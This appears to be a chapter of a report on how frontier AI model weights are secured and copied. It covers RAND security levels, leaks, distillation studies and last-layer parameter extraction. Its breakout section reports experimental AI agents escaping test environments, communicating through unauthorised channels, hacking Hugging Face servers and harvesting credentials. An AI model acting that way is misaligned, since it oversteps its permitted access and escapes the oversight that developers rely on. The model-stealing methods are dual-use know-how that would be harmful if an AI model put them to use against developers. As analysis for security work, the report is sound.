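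### How secure outsiders think the companies are

Developers' commitments describe what they intend to do, and RAND accepted that many details of companies' defences cannot responsibly be published. The best-known outside estimates of their security therefore come from individual experts who know people in the field.

In the February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish estimated that most leading developers were somewhere between SL2 and SL3, with quite a bit of variation. He thought they could repel most opportunistic attackers, but not every well-resourced criminal group, and certainly not a state that made them a priority. Ladish called this an "informed guess", based on his experience in Anthropic's security team, which he had left in 2022, and on conversations with RAND's researchers. He said he did not know enough to judge RAND's figure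 of up to five years to reach SL5.

In *Security*, a talk given fifteen months later, Lisa Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were at the end of SL2 and moving toward a solid SL3. She said a few of the most advanced might have begun on SL4, while some others were still far behind. She based the estimate on her own dealings with the companies and noted that none of it was public. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American developers to be able to reach SL5 by about 2028.

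The two estimates agree and suggest slow improvement, but they are not strong confirmation of each other, because both speakers used RAND's categories, belonged to the same small professional circle, and led organisations that exist to draw attention to such risks or weaknesses. Neither speaker reported an inspection. Outsiders can check that a policy exists and read how a company has changed it, but they cannot check how many people can access the weights, how often the company tests its defences, or what the results were.

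In May 2025, according to Thiergart, some developers still sometimes kept weights on researchers' own machines, including laptops. RAND's SL2 requires a company to store them only on servers. A developer could therefore have some SL3 or SL4 measures and still lack a basic one, and a thief needs only one way in. RAND similarly noted that excellent protection for one copy of the weights does not help if a less secure copy is left elsewhere.

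Some outside checking may be coming. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on its models and aims to have independent experts review them. For models that reach the automated-research threshold, it plans to have at least one external party review, among other things, its security research and its monitoring of internal development. Since April 2026, the trust that helps govern the company has also been able to request such reviews. The public versions will omit sensitive details, so readers must still rely on the reviewer's judgement, but that is better than relying on the company's alone.

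### Leaks and the silence about thefts

Model weights have leaked from developers at least twice. In late February 2023 Meta began giving its LLaMA language model to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download. In January 2024 the head of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that a model circulating online was an old Mistral model, leaked by an employee of a customer with early access. According to RAND, one of these leaks, and arguably both, irreversibly released a model that was among the most capable of its time.

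In both cases the developer had given copies to outsiders and one of them passed a copy on, so nobody had to break into the developer's computers. The advice of 2022 and 2023 to give the weights only to people who need them for their jobs rules out sending them to large numbers of researchers. The leaks provide little evidence about whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google could keep out a professional thief.

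There appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of weights from any of those three companies up to December 2026. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the most capable thieves are the least likely to be noticed. RAND observed that most intrusions by persistent, well-resourced groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Ladish pointed to leaked records from the US National Security Agency, in which most of the targets had never appeared in a public breach report. He expected that a state had already stolen weights or other crucial secrets from an AI company, but offered no specific case.

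A company that discovers an intrusion may also keep quiet about it. According to TheBlaze, OpenAI neither announced a 2023 intrusion into its systems nor informed the FBI at the time. The public did not hear of it for more than a year. The attacker apparently did not get any weights.

A thief would also have good reason to keep the theft secret. A state could run a stolen model inside its own agencies, where no outsider would see its answers. A criminal selling access to one would be easier to catch. The lack of any known case is therefore stronger evidence that careless or boastful thieves have not stolen weights than that intelligence services have not. The early advisers worried most about intelligence services.

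### Models that broke out of their test environments

In his nearcast, Karnofsky treated internal security as a way to contain the developer's own AI systems as well as to keep thieves out. Much more is publicly known about how well companies have done at containment than at preventing theft, and they did badly at containment in 2026.

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and tools, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its computers. Days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). The models were experimental agents, systems that carry out long tasks without supervision, and they had broken out of OpenAI's test environments.

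OpenAI's technical report followed in late August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, which are usually passwords, keys or similar credentials that programs use to prove their identity to each other. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

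OpenAI's monitoring had produced warnings in this case, but the company did not act on them soon enough. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed that an agent was exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel and that models were accessing the internet without permission. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that a security alert on 27 June flagged similar activity, and that the staff who responded decided not to stop the test. OpenAI later accepted that some of the signals should have led it to intervene earlier.

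How close the agents came to taking any model weights depends on what those 956 secrets would have opened. But RAND lists exposed credentials among the 38 ways of getting at weights, so an agent that collects hundreds of them has made considerable progress toward stealing a model.

The incident is also the closest thing to a public test of a frontier developer's internal defences. A model under test starts on the company's own machines, much like an employee with limited access. Thiergart had argued a year earlier that developers should treat their AI systems as a new kind of insider threat. On that view, the breakout is better evidence about SL3, the level at which a company should be able to contain a disgruntled employee, than about OpenAI's defences against outsiders. One incident is not enough to grade a company, and the agents were unusually capable hackers, but it suggests that "a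 solid SL3" would have been a generous estimate for the systems they got into.

OpenAI responded by putting some of its most advanced work on hold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* describes stronger isolation for untrusted code, tighter limits on network connections, the removal of shared services that might be vulnerable, and fewer permanent access rights. The strictest controls apply to OpenAI's Astra models, which the company thought might reach its Critical threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI was also still improving how it collected and monitored security logs.

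These steps closely resemble the early advice. In July 2023, Anthropic urged every developer to abolish standing access, and RAND's SL2 already requires a company to log all sensitive interactions. OpenAI may well have followed both for its weights and fallen short elsewhere. Ladish and Heim warned in 2022 that security is hard to add to a system later, and OpenAI experienced this when a significant number of jobs had to wait while engineers moved them to safer environments.

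The first round of repairs was not enough. OpenAI again paused the training and testing of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes arrangements made after that second pause.

### Why developers aim below SL5

Developers have not yet had time to close some of the gap. If the full research programme for SL5 takes about five years from RAND's interim report of October 2023, it would not be complete before late 2028. The SL5 Task Force was working to about the same date. By that schedule, developers are not yet late. But Thiergart wanted the work done within one or two years, because she thought AI that matches human abilities might arrive in under two. She judged that the effort had begun about three years too late.

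Money is a second reason. Ladish's figure of a third of an AI company's budget is still a guess, but one actual figure became available in 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the company uses during development. This monitoring is for watching models, not protecting weights from theft, so its cost would come on top of much of what SL5 requires.

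Strong security also slows research, which may matter more to these companies than the financial cost. RAND expected SL4 to demand much greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it, and its experts disagreed most about measures that required such sacrifices. Some said a company could not secure its weights without cutting the number of people with access to a few dozen at most, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Good interfaces reduce this conflict, because researchers lose little if they can do the same work without reading the weights. Thiergart's list of unsolved problems at SL5 includes whether a company could go on answering customers' queries at all.

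Ladish thought commercial interest might take companies to SL3 and some of them to SL4, but very probably not to SL5. The record to 2026 fits this fairly well, since the commitments cluster around SL2 and SL3, with SL4 as something to recommend or prepare for. The record also fits the simpler explanation that SL5 was not yet possible, so it does not prove that incentives kept companies from reaching it.

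However much it spends, a company cannot run government background checks on its staff, and it can hardly know which of its suppliers a foreign intelligence service has infiltrated. Thiergart argued that the government and several industries will have to build SL5 together, unlike the lower levels, but that the government's usual methods would not work in AI companies without changes. Security clearances take too long, she argued, and many of the best engineers are foreign citizens whom the companies could not replace. Dividing a project into sealed compartments, as secret government programmes do, would slow the research too much, and few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. She proposed that governments reward companies for reaching SL4 or SL5, for example with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations, and that intelligence agencies help to test their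 defences.

The companies' explanation is competition. Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on all developers together. It says that if one developer paused to put strong protections in place while the rest continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore says it cannot commit to SL4 unilaterally, though it has made some commitments that apply when it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. It would prefer outside bodies, ideally backed by governments, to hold every frontier developer to a common standard. Participating companies would then not have to treat one another as threats to their weights.

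The argument is somewhat persuasive for theft in particular. A thief who wants a powerful model can pick the least protected of several similar ones, so a company that reaches SL4 alone may only divert the thief to a competitor. The early advisers had raised a related problem when they warned that the market would not pay for enough security.

Anthropic's argument works less well for a company that is clearly ahead. Nobody else has that company's best model, so a thief who wants it has to get past the company's own defences, whatever its competitors do. The early advice was mainly addressed to careful developers with this kind of lead to protect. The argument also began as a case against stopping development unilaterally, and a developer can strengthen its security without stopping. Doing so would raise its costs and slow its research, which would shrink its lead. Whether that is a good trade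 depends on how quickly competitors could catch up without stealing anything.

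## Copying models from their outputs: the first results, up to 2024

A competitor that cannot steal a model's weights can still buy its outputs and use them to train another model (distillation) or to try to work out the original's weights (parameter extraction). By mid-2024 nobody had publicly produced a good copy of a frontier model by either method, and many specialists thought exposing a model's outputs was much less risky than exposing its weights. That view was based on experiments, but later work has made it out of date.

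### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

Distillation began as a way to make models cheaper to run. Averaging the predictions of several neural networks usually gives better results than using one, but running them all for every user is expensive. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already shown that the knowledge of a large group of models could be compressed into a single small one. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) developed the idea further and called their version "distillation".

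Their method uses more than the teacher's final answer. A network that classifies images gives every possible label a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. For a photo of a BMW, a good network puts nearly all the probability on "car", but the tiny probability it gives "garbage truck" is still many times larger than the one it gives "carrot". Unlike the label "car" alone, these small probabilities contain information about which things resemble each other.

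The difficulty is that numbers so close to zero have little influence on training. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) calls such lopsided probabilities "peaky". Hinton and his co-authors flatten them with a temperature, T:

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ / T)

Here pᵢ is the teacher's probability for label i, vᵢ is its logit for that label, exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over all the labels j. Networks normally use a temperature of 1. A higher one spreads the probability more evenly without changing the order of the labels. Suppose the teacher's logits for the BMW are 10, 5 and 0:

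| | Car | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Probability at T = 1 | 99.3% | 0.67% | 0.0045% |
| Probability at T = 5 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

At T = 5 the scores become 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so "car" gets 7.39 / 11.11, or 66.5%.

The student produces its own probabilities in the same way, and training adjusts its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong it is:

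L = α T² C(p, q) + (1 − α) C(y, r)

- p and q are the softened probabilities of the teacher and the student, both at temperature T.
- y is the correct answer, written as 1 for the right label and 0 for every other.
- r is the student's ordinary probabilities, at a temperature of 1.
- C is the cross-entropy, C(a, b) = −Σᵢ aᵢ log bᵢ, which for a given a is smallest when b matches it.
- α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each part counts.

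The first part rewards the student for matching the teacher, and the second for giving the correct answer. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when they gave the second part much less weight. The factor T² compensates for higher temperatures, which shrink the corrections that the first part makes to the student. Without it, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the two parts.

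Suppose one student matches the teacher exactly and another has the logits for "garbage truck" and "carrot" swapped. Both give "car" 99.3% at the normal temperature (T = 1), so they have the same loss on the correct label. At T = 5, C(p, q) is 0.83 for the first student and 0.99 for the second, so training to reduce it pushes the second student to correct the swap. At T = 1, the difference in C(p, q) would be only 0.03.

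This worked well on a standard test of recognising handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors. A smaller one made 146 when it learned from the correct labels alone, but only 74 when it also learned to match the large network's softened probabilities. In another run, Hinton and his co-authors removed every 3 from the images used to train the student. After they adjusted the values that biased the student against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, though it had never seen one in training. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

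### When the teacher returns only text

Hinton's team owned the teacher and could read every probability. A customer of a commercial language model usually gets only text, and does not know the model's design or training data. Distillation is still possible, in a simpler form:

1. Collect prompts that cover the abilities the student should learn. A language model can write more of them in the style of a few examples.
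2. Send the prompts to the teacher and save its answers.
3. Discard duplicates, answers in the wrong language and anything else that would make poor training material.
4. Train the student to predict each saved answer, one token at a time.

The loss in the last step is L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and q is the probability the student assigns to that token given the prompt and the preceding tokens of the answer. This is the second part of the Hinton loss, with the teacher's tokens in place of the correct label.

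Without the probabilities, the student loses the information about near misses. If the network in the BMW example returned only a randomly drawn label, a customer would need about 150 queries, on average, to see "garbage truck" once, and about 22,000 to see "carrot". A language model chooses each token this way from tens of thousands of candidates, and the customer sees only the one chosen. The student then learns that one answer as though no other wording were acceptable.

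A long answer partly makes up for this, because it contains many tokens and may include the steps used to reach the result. Answers with these steps became much more important when developers began to distil reasoning traces.

### Alpaca

In March 2023 a Stanford University group showed how cheap the text-only method could be. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) started with the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, the Meta model whose weights had leaked shortly before. LLaMA could continue a piece of text but had not been trained to follow instructions. The teacher model was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation.

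The group took 175 instructions and answers written by people and had the teacher produce more in the same style, until they had 52,000. This cost less than $500 in API fees. Training the student took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips and cost less than $100.

Five of the student authors then compared the two models' answers without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's in 90 cases and the teacher's in 89. The result surprised them, and they acknowledged that the test was limited in scale and variety. Many of the tasks, such as writing emails and social media posts, mainly require fluency. Alpaca also seemed to make things up more often than its teacher. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which lost that status in 1974.

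OpenAI's terms prohibited using its model to develop competitors, and the group restricted Alpaca to academic research partly for that reason. But they published the training data and the method, so others could train a similar model without querying OpenAI.

Some people saw this as the end of the leading companies' advantage. According to a LessWrong thread about Alpaca, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, thought people had underestimated the importance of such cheap fine-tuning. Vicuna was another imitation model, and its developers claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

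### "The False Promise"

Two months after Alpaca, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, tested these claims more thoroughly in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). They trained student models on ChatGPT's answers, varying the models' size from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and the amount of training text from 0.3 to 150 million tokens.

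The group got most of this text without contacting OpenAI, so a developer monitoring only its own API would have seen nothing unusual. About 50,000 usable conversations came from ShareGPT, a website where ChatGPT users had posted them. The group added some 27,000 answers from a published research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat channels.

The first results looked as good as Alpaca's. About 70 crowd workers, paid roughly $15 an hour, compared answers to 255 new prompts without knowing which model had written them. They rated about 70% of the best student model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The group also used GPT-4 as a judge, and its ratings showed the same pattern.

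Benchmarks with fixed correct answers showed something quite different. The group tested general knowledge and problem solving, programming, and factual questions of the kind people type into a search engine. Training on the broad collection of conversations did not improve the students on any of these, and more of it sometimes made them worse. The group also tried a narrower approach, in which ChatGPT wrote 6,000 question-and-answer pairs resembling those in the factual test, called Natural Questions. The scores on that test were:

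| Training added to LLaMA | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The narrow training therefore closed almost two-thirds of the gap for the larger student, while the broad training widened it.

The crowd workers had been responding largely to style. Before training, LLaMA used a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so in 81%, almost as often as a second ChatGPT answer to the same question. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, both models explained the difference between two machine-learning methods with an opening paragraph, a list and a summary, but LLaMA's explanation was completely wrong while ChatGPT's was mostly correct. A rater who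 did not know the subject could easily have missed this, and the researchers had already left out programming questions because crowd workers could not judge them reliably.

Students probably picked up style faster than facts because thousands of answers share the same tone and layout, while a particular fact may appear only once or not at all. Gudibande and colleagues argued that a model gets most of its knowledge from its original training, on perhaps a thousand times more text than they had used for imitation. On this view, fine-tuning mainly trains a model to use knowledge it already has. It may even do harm if the teacher has much more knowledge than the student, because the student learns to answer confidently even when it lacks the relevant knowledge.

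The students also became less toxic because they had learned from ChatGPT to decline some requests. So a developer could use imitation instead of paying people to write good example answers, provided it already had a strong model.

The group concluded that the most useful thing open-source developers could do was build better base models, meaning the models before any such fine-tuning. Moving from a smaller LLaMA to a larger one improved scores much more than adding imitation data did. Companies that had built a lead through data, computing power or better algorithms therefore had fairly little to fear from imitators, though a company whose only advantage was its fine-tuning data was more exposed.

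The study shows only that up to 150 million tokens of mostly casual conversation did not make a small model broadly as capable as ChatGPT, a narrower claim than its title suggests. The researchers said that matching ChatGPT broadly would take a far larger and more varied dataset, and they did not know whether that was feasible. They had not tried choosing the prompts more cleverly or using ChatGPT to grade the small model's own attempts. They also wrote that if two groups had equally good base models, one could easily mimic the behaviour of the other's model.

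### Recovering the weights themselves

The term "model stealing" covers both distillation and parameter extraction. Parameter extraction aims to recover the teacher's own parameters, whereas a distiller only needs a student that performs well, whatever its parameters are. Before 2024, researchers had recovered complete networks only when they were small and of a simple type.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, were the first to extract exact parameters from a commercial language model through its API. They recovered the last layer. A language model turns a prompt into a list of h numbers, known as its hidden state, and the last layer converts these into one logit for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary:

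logits = W · g(p)

Here p is the prompt, g(p) is the hidden state it leads to, and W is the last layer, a grid of l rows and h columns. The vocabulary size, l, is much larger than the size of the hidden state, h. In the smallest LLaMA, l is 32,000 and h is 4,096, so the 32,000 logits can vary in only 4,096 independent ways. An outsider who collects the logits for enough prompts can count those ways and find h. The outsider can also work out W from the same data, apart from an unknown h-by-h grid of numbers that mixes its columns.

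For less than $20, the researchers recovered the last layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found that their hidden states had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers respectively. They also found the size of the hidden state in two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a widely used model, for about $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting the full last layer would cost up to $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other, but did not do so, to keep the weights secure. OpenAI had given permission for the experiment and confirmed the results. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive.

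Nobody could run the stolen layer as a chatbot, because it only translates a hidden state into words, and all the other layers are needed to produce that hidden state. In the smallest LLaMA, W has about 131 million parameters, or 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the next layer, because the operations between layers are not linear, so the counting argument no longer applies. More than two years later, the attack still had not gone further. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) attributes this to limits on what a model's outputs reveal, not to "a missing trick".

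The experiment showed that an ordinary API could leak some exact weights, which few people had expected. But the researchers saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and left open whether attacks like theirs posed a greater threat than distillation already did.

### What specialists believed in 2024

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* appeared two months after Carlini's paper. Its list of 38 attacks includes extraction as well as distillation. In its estimates of how likely each attack is to succeed, a score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points. Two ordinary attacks are included here for comparison:

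| Attack | Amateurs | Professional hackers | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Leading state hackers | Top-priority state operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Bribing staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Manipulating staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

RAND's scores for distillation look strangely low given that its amateur attacker has a budget of up to $1,000 and the Stanford group had spent less than $600 on Alpaca. The likely explanation is that RAND counted an attack as successful only if it helped the attacker steal the weights, and it described distillation as a route to "a functional equivalent" of them, which Alpaca was far from being. The low scores therefore reflect doubt that a distilled model would be as good as the original, rather than the difficulty of distillation.

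RAND marked both scores as liable to change very rapidly. At SL3 it also recommended limiting how many answers a customer could get with the same login details, an early and modest defence against both attacks.

RAND's experts disagreed more sharply about extraction, with views ranging from "very easy to obviously infeasible". In the podcast interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, lead author Sella Nevo explained the case that it is infeasible. If a model's weights contain 10 trillion bits of information, nobody can reconstruct them from a billion bits of answers.

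Nevo thought this a serious obstacle but not a proof. A thief might not need all the information, because models often work reasonably well with each weight rounded to a quarter of its original number of bits. Many frontier models also consist of several parts, perhaps eight, and one part might be enough for a particular purpose. Rounding the weights and copying only one part would reduce the 10 trillion bits to about 300 billion. ChatGPT was producing at least 100 billion bits of answers a day, so someone who could secretly generate a tenth of its traffic would collect 300 billion bits in about a month.

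This shows that enough information might get out, but not that anyone could reconstruct the weights from it. To argue that someone might, Nevo used a comparison with cryptography. Early mobile phones protected a secret key with a function that experts had designed to be irreversible. Researchers first needed at least 50,000 queries to recover the key, and a few years later they needed eight. Nobody designed neural networks to resist this kind of attack. The comparison is a good reason for caution, though a phone's key is tiny compared with a language model, and Nevo accepted that this was a real difference.

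Nevo called it "broadly reasonable" to say that a lower-quality copy made by distillation was not a concern, but warned against overconfidence. The field was young, and a student trained on a teacher's outputs sometimes did better than the teacher. Many open models already got part of their ability from closed ones. Someone distilling a model also didn't need its training data or much of the know-how behind it. Nevo found it plausible that distillation would become a major concern.

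### Whether it was reasonable to rank outputs below weights

For the models of 2023 and early 2024, it made sense to put protecting weights ahead of preventing imitation. Stolen weights would have given a thief everything the model could do, while the best public attempts at broad imitation produced small models that copied ChatGPT's style but had much less of its knowledge. Weights were also easier to protect without hurting the business, because a company can keep them on a few guarded machines but has to show its model's answers to paying customers.

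The evidence was a much weaker guide to the next few years. The Berkeley study had measured what happens when a weak student copies a much stronger teacher. Well-funded rivals with good base models of their own were in a different position, and they were among those the early advisers feared most. Gudibande and colleagues made this point in their conclusion, but it was harder to remember than the paper's title.

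The success of narrow imitation also deserved more weight, because someone who wants help with one dangerous task does not need a student that is good at everything. The study did not settle how serious this was, because its narrow test involved trivia, and the base model may already have known many of the answers. A skill the student lacked entirely might have been much harder to copy.

The early advisers' argument for securing weights years in advance also applied to outputs. It would have justified studying how well distillation worked with stronger student models and watching for customers who collected answers in bulk, even while weights remained the first priority. By June 2026, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) was describing distillation as a way to bypass the expensive defences that American companies had built around their weights.

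## Reasoning models and DeepSeek-R1, 2024 to 2025

The Berkeley researchers had tried to copy ChatGPT mostly from casual conversations, which contain little step-by-step working. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers, and often checks a step or abandons an approach. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high-school students, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 scored 74% and GPT-4o 9% with a single attempt at each problem.

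### Why working is worth more than an answer

One AIME question that year described a game in which two players take turns removing one or four tokens from a stack, and whoever takes the last token wins. It asked for how many stacks of up to 2,024 tokens the second player can force a win. The answer is 809. A student model trained on the answer alone gets only that number, while one trained on the teacher's reasoning trace also gets the steps that lead to it. The trace works through the smallest stacks, shows that the second player wins with 2, 5, 7, 10 and 12 tokens, derives the rule and then counts, and these steps are useful for other problems too.

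A program can also check many of these answers, by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. A distiller can therefore have the teacher attempt the same problem many times and keep only the attempts that reach a correct answer, which is called rejection sampling. If the teacher solves a problem one time in four, 16 independent attempts will include at least one success about 99% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁶). The student then trains on better answers than the teacher usually produces. This filtering is much harder to do with essays or legal advice.

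A correct final answer does not guarantee good reasoning, though. A distiller who already has a set of solved problems might show the teacher each answer and ask for the steps. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a student trained on such traces scored 16.2 percentage points lower on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, than one trained on traces that a model wrote without seeing the answer. Most of the harm came from traces that stated the answer early instead of deriving it. Telling the teacher to derive the result first recovered about two-thirds of the loss.

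OpenAI hid o1's raw traces from users and showed them a model-generated summary instead. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the traces, for example for signs that a model was manipulating the user. Monitoring works only if the model can write freely, so OpenAI did not want to train the traces to follow its policies, and it did not want customers to see traces without that training. OpenAI did not explain the competitive advantage, but in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison interpreted it as a wish to stop others from training on OpenAI's reasoning work.

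### DeepSeek's distillation experiment

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that scored about as well as o1 in mathematics. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes how DeepSeek distilled R1's abilities into six smaller models.

An intermediate version of R1 generated most of the data. DeepSeek had it attempt each problem several times and kept the correct attempts, except those that mixed languages or were hard to read. This produced about 600,000 reasoning samples, nearly all in mathematics and code. DeepSeek added about 200,000 samples of other kinds, such as writing, factual questions and translation, partly from the training data of its earlier model DeepSeek-V3. The mathematics samples averaged about 6,100 tokens each. The full set contained about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 30 times as many as the largest set the Berkeley group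 had used.

The students were open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek fine-tuned them on the samples, going through the collection two or three times. It did not train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems itself and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

The table gives some of the scores, as percentages. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 PhD-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench of programming problems.

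| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled Llama, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
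| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The smallest student, which could run on a laptop, beat GPT-4o at mathematics. But it was far behind in science and programming, and it had started from a version of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics.

The two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models allow a more direct comparison because they started from the same base model. DeepSeek trained one by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. If each step covered 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, as DeepSeek describes, the model made over five million attempts. The other learned by copying R1's working and did better on every test, by more than 25 points on AIME. DeepSeek concluded that small models relying on reinforcement learning need enormous computing power and may still not match distilled ones, but that going beyond the existing frontier may require stronger base models and more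 reinforcement learning.

This comparison leaves out the cost of producing the teacher. That is reasonable for a distiller who uses another company's model, since that company has already paid for the teacher.

### A thousand examples

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how little data would suffice. They collected 59,029 questions, most of them mathematical, and used the API of a Google reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental, to get a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted samples and any question that either of two Qwen models could solve. They then chose 1,000 of the remaining 24,496 across 50 subjects, favouring long traces.

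Training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. At the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for renting a similar chip, that is about $14, not counting the cost of the traces. The scores were:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before the training | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| After training on 1,000 examples | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
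| The same model, made to think longer | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |

To make the model think longer, the researchers prevented it from stopping and added the word "Wait", which often led it to find a mistake. With this trick, the model came close to the 60.0% that its teacher, Gemini, scored on AIME. However, o1-preview remained far ahead in science.

The choice of examples mattered greatly. Training on a thousand chosen at random from the better-formatted samples gave only 36.7% on AIME. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3% but took 394 chip-hours instead of seven. The choice of teacher also mattered. A week after releasing the model, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced Gemini's traces with R1's for the same questions, and the score on the new 2025 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, without the added "Wait".

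Strict checking was less essential than one might expect. An automated grader judged only 53.6% of the original 1,000 solutions correct. The researchers deliberately kept the wrong ones because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning. A failed attempt can still show how to break up a problem or test a guess.

### What the results did to the pessimism of 2023

The 1,000 examples contained 4.7 million tokens, about a thirtieth as many as the Berkeley group's largest set of conversations. Yet training on them raised scores on tests with fixed answers, which training on the conversations had not done.

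Muennighoff and colleagues suspected that the student model could already reason, because its original training on trillions of tokens of text had included large amounts of reasoning, and that the thousand examples merely activated this ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) includes the same experiment but presents it as a discovery that reasoning ability is latent in a model's original weights.

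If so, Gudibande and colleagues were largely right about what fine-tuning does. But their reassurance to the leading companies had become less convincing by early 2025, because anyone could then download a base model good enough for a small amount of imitation to improve it greatly.

But a latent ability can still take a lot of training to bring out. DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning run reached 47.0% on AIME after millions of attempts, while a model of the same size reached 50.0% after training on a thousand of a teacher model's reasoning traces. The two started from different versions of Qwen, and on an exam of 30 problems a three-point gap is about one problem. Even so, the traces evidently replaced a great deal of trial and error. Nobody has cleanly separated how much of the result came from the traces and how much from the base model.

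It is also unclear how close a student can get to its teacher. DeepSeek reports that its distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored 7 points below R1 on AIME 2024. A later table by Muennighoff and colleagues, which combines results from several sources, shows a gap of a little over 20 points on both the 2024 and 2025 exams. The 2025 exam could not have been in either model's training data.

Competition mathematics suits distillation unusually well because the problems are self-contained and have answers a program can check. The early advisers worried about abilities such as helping someone develop a biological weapon, which also depend on specialised knowledge and practical judgement. The smaller gains in science suggest such abilities may be harder to copy, but a multiple-choice exam measures this only roughly.

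### Where R1's own ability came from

DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models openly, using its own teacher. The dispute was over whether R1 itself owed its ability to OpenAI's models.

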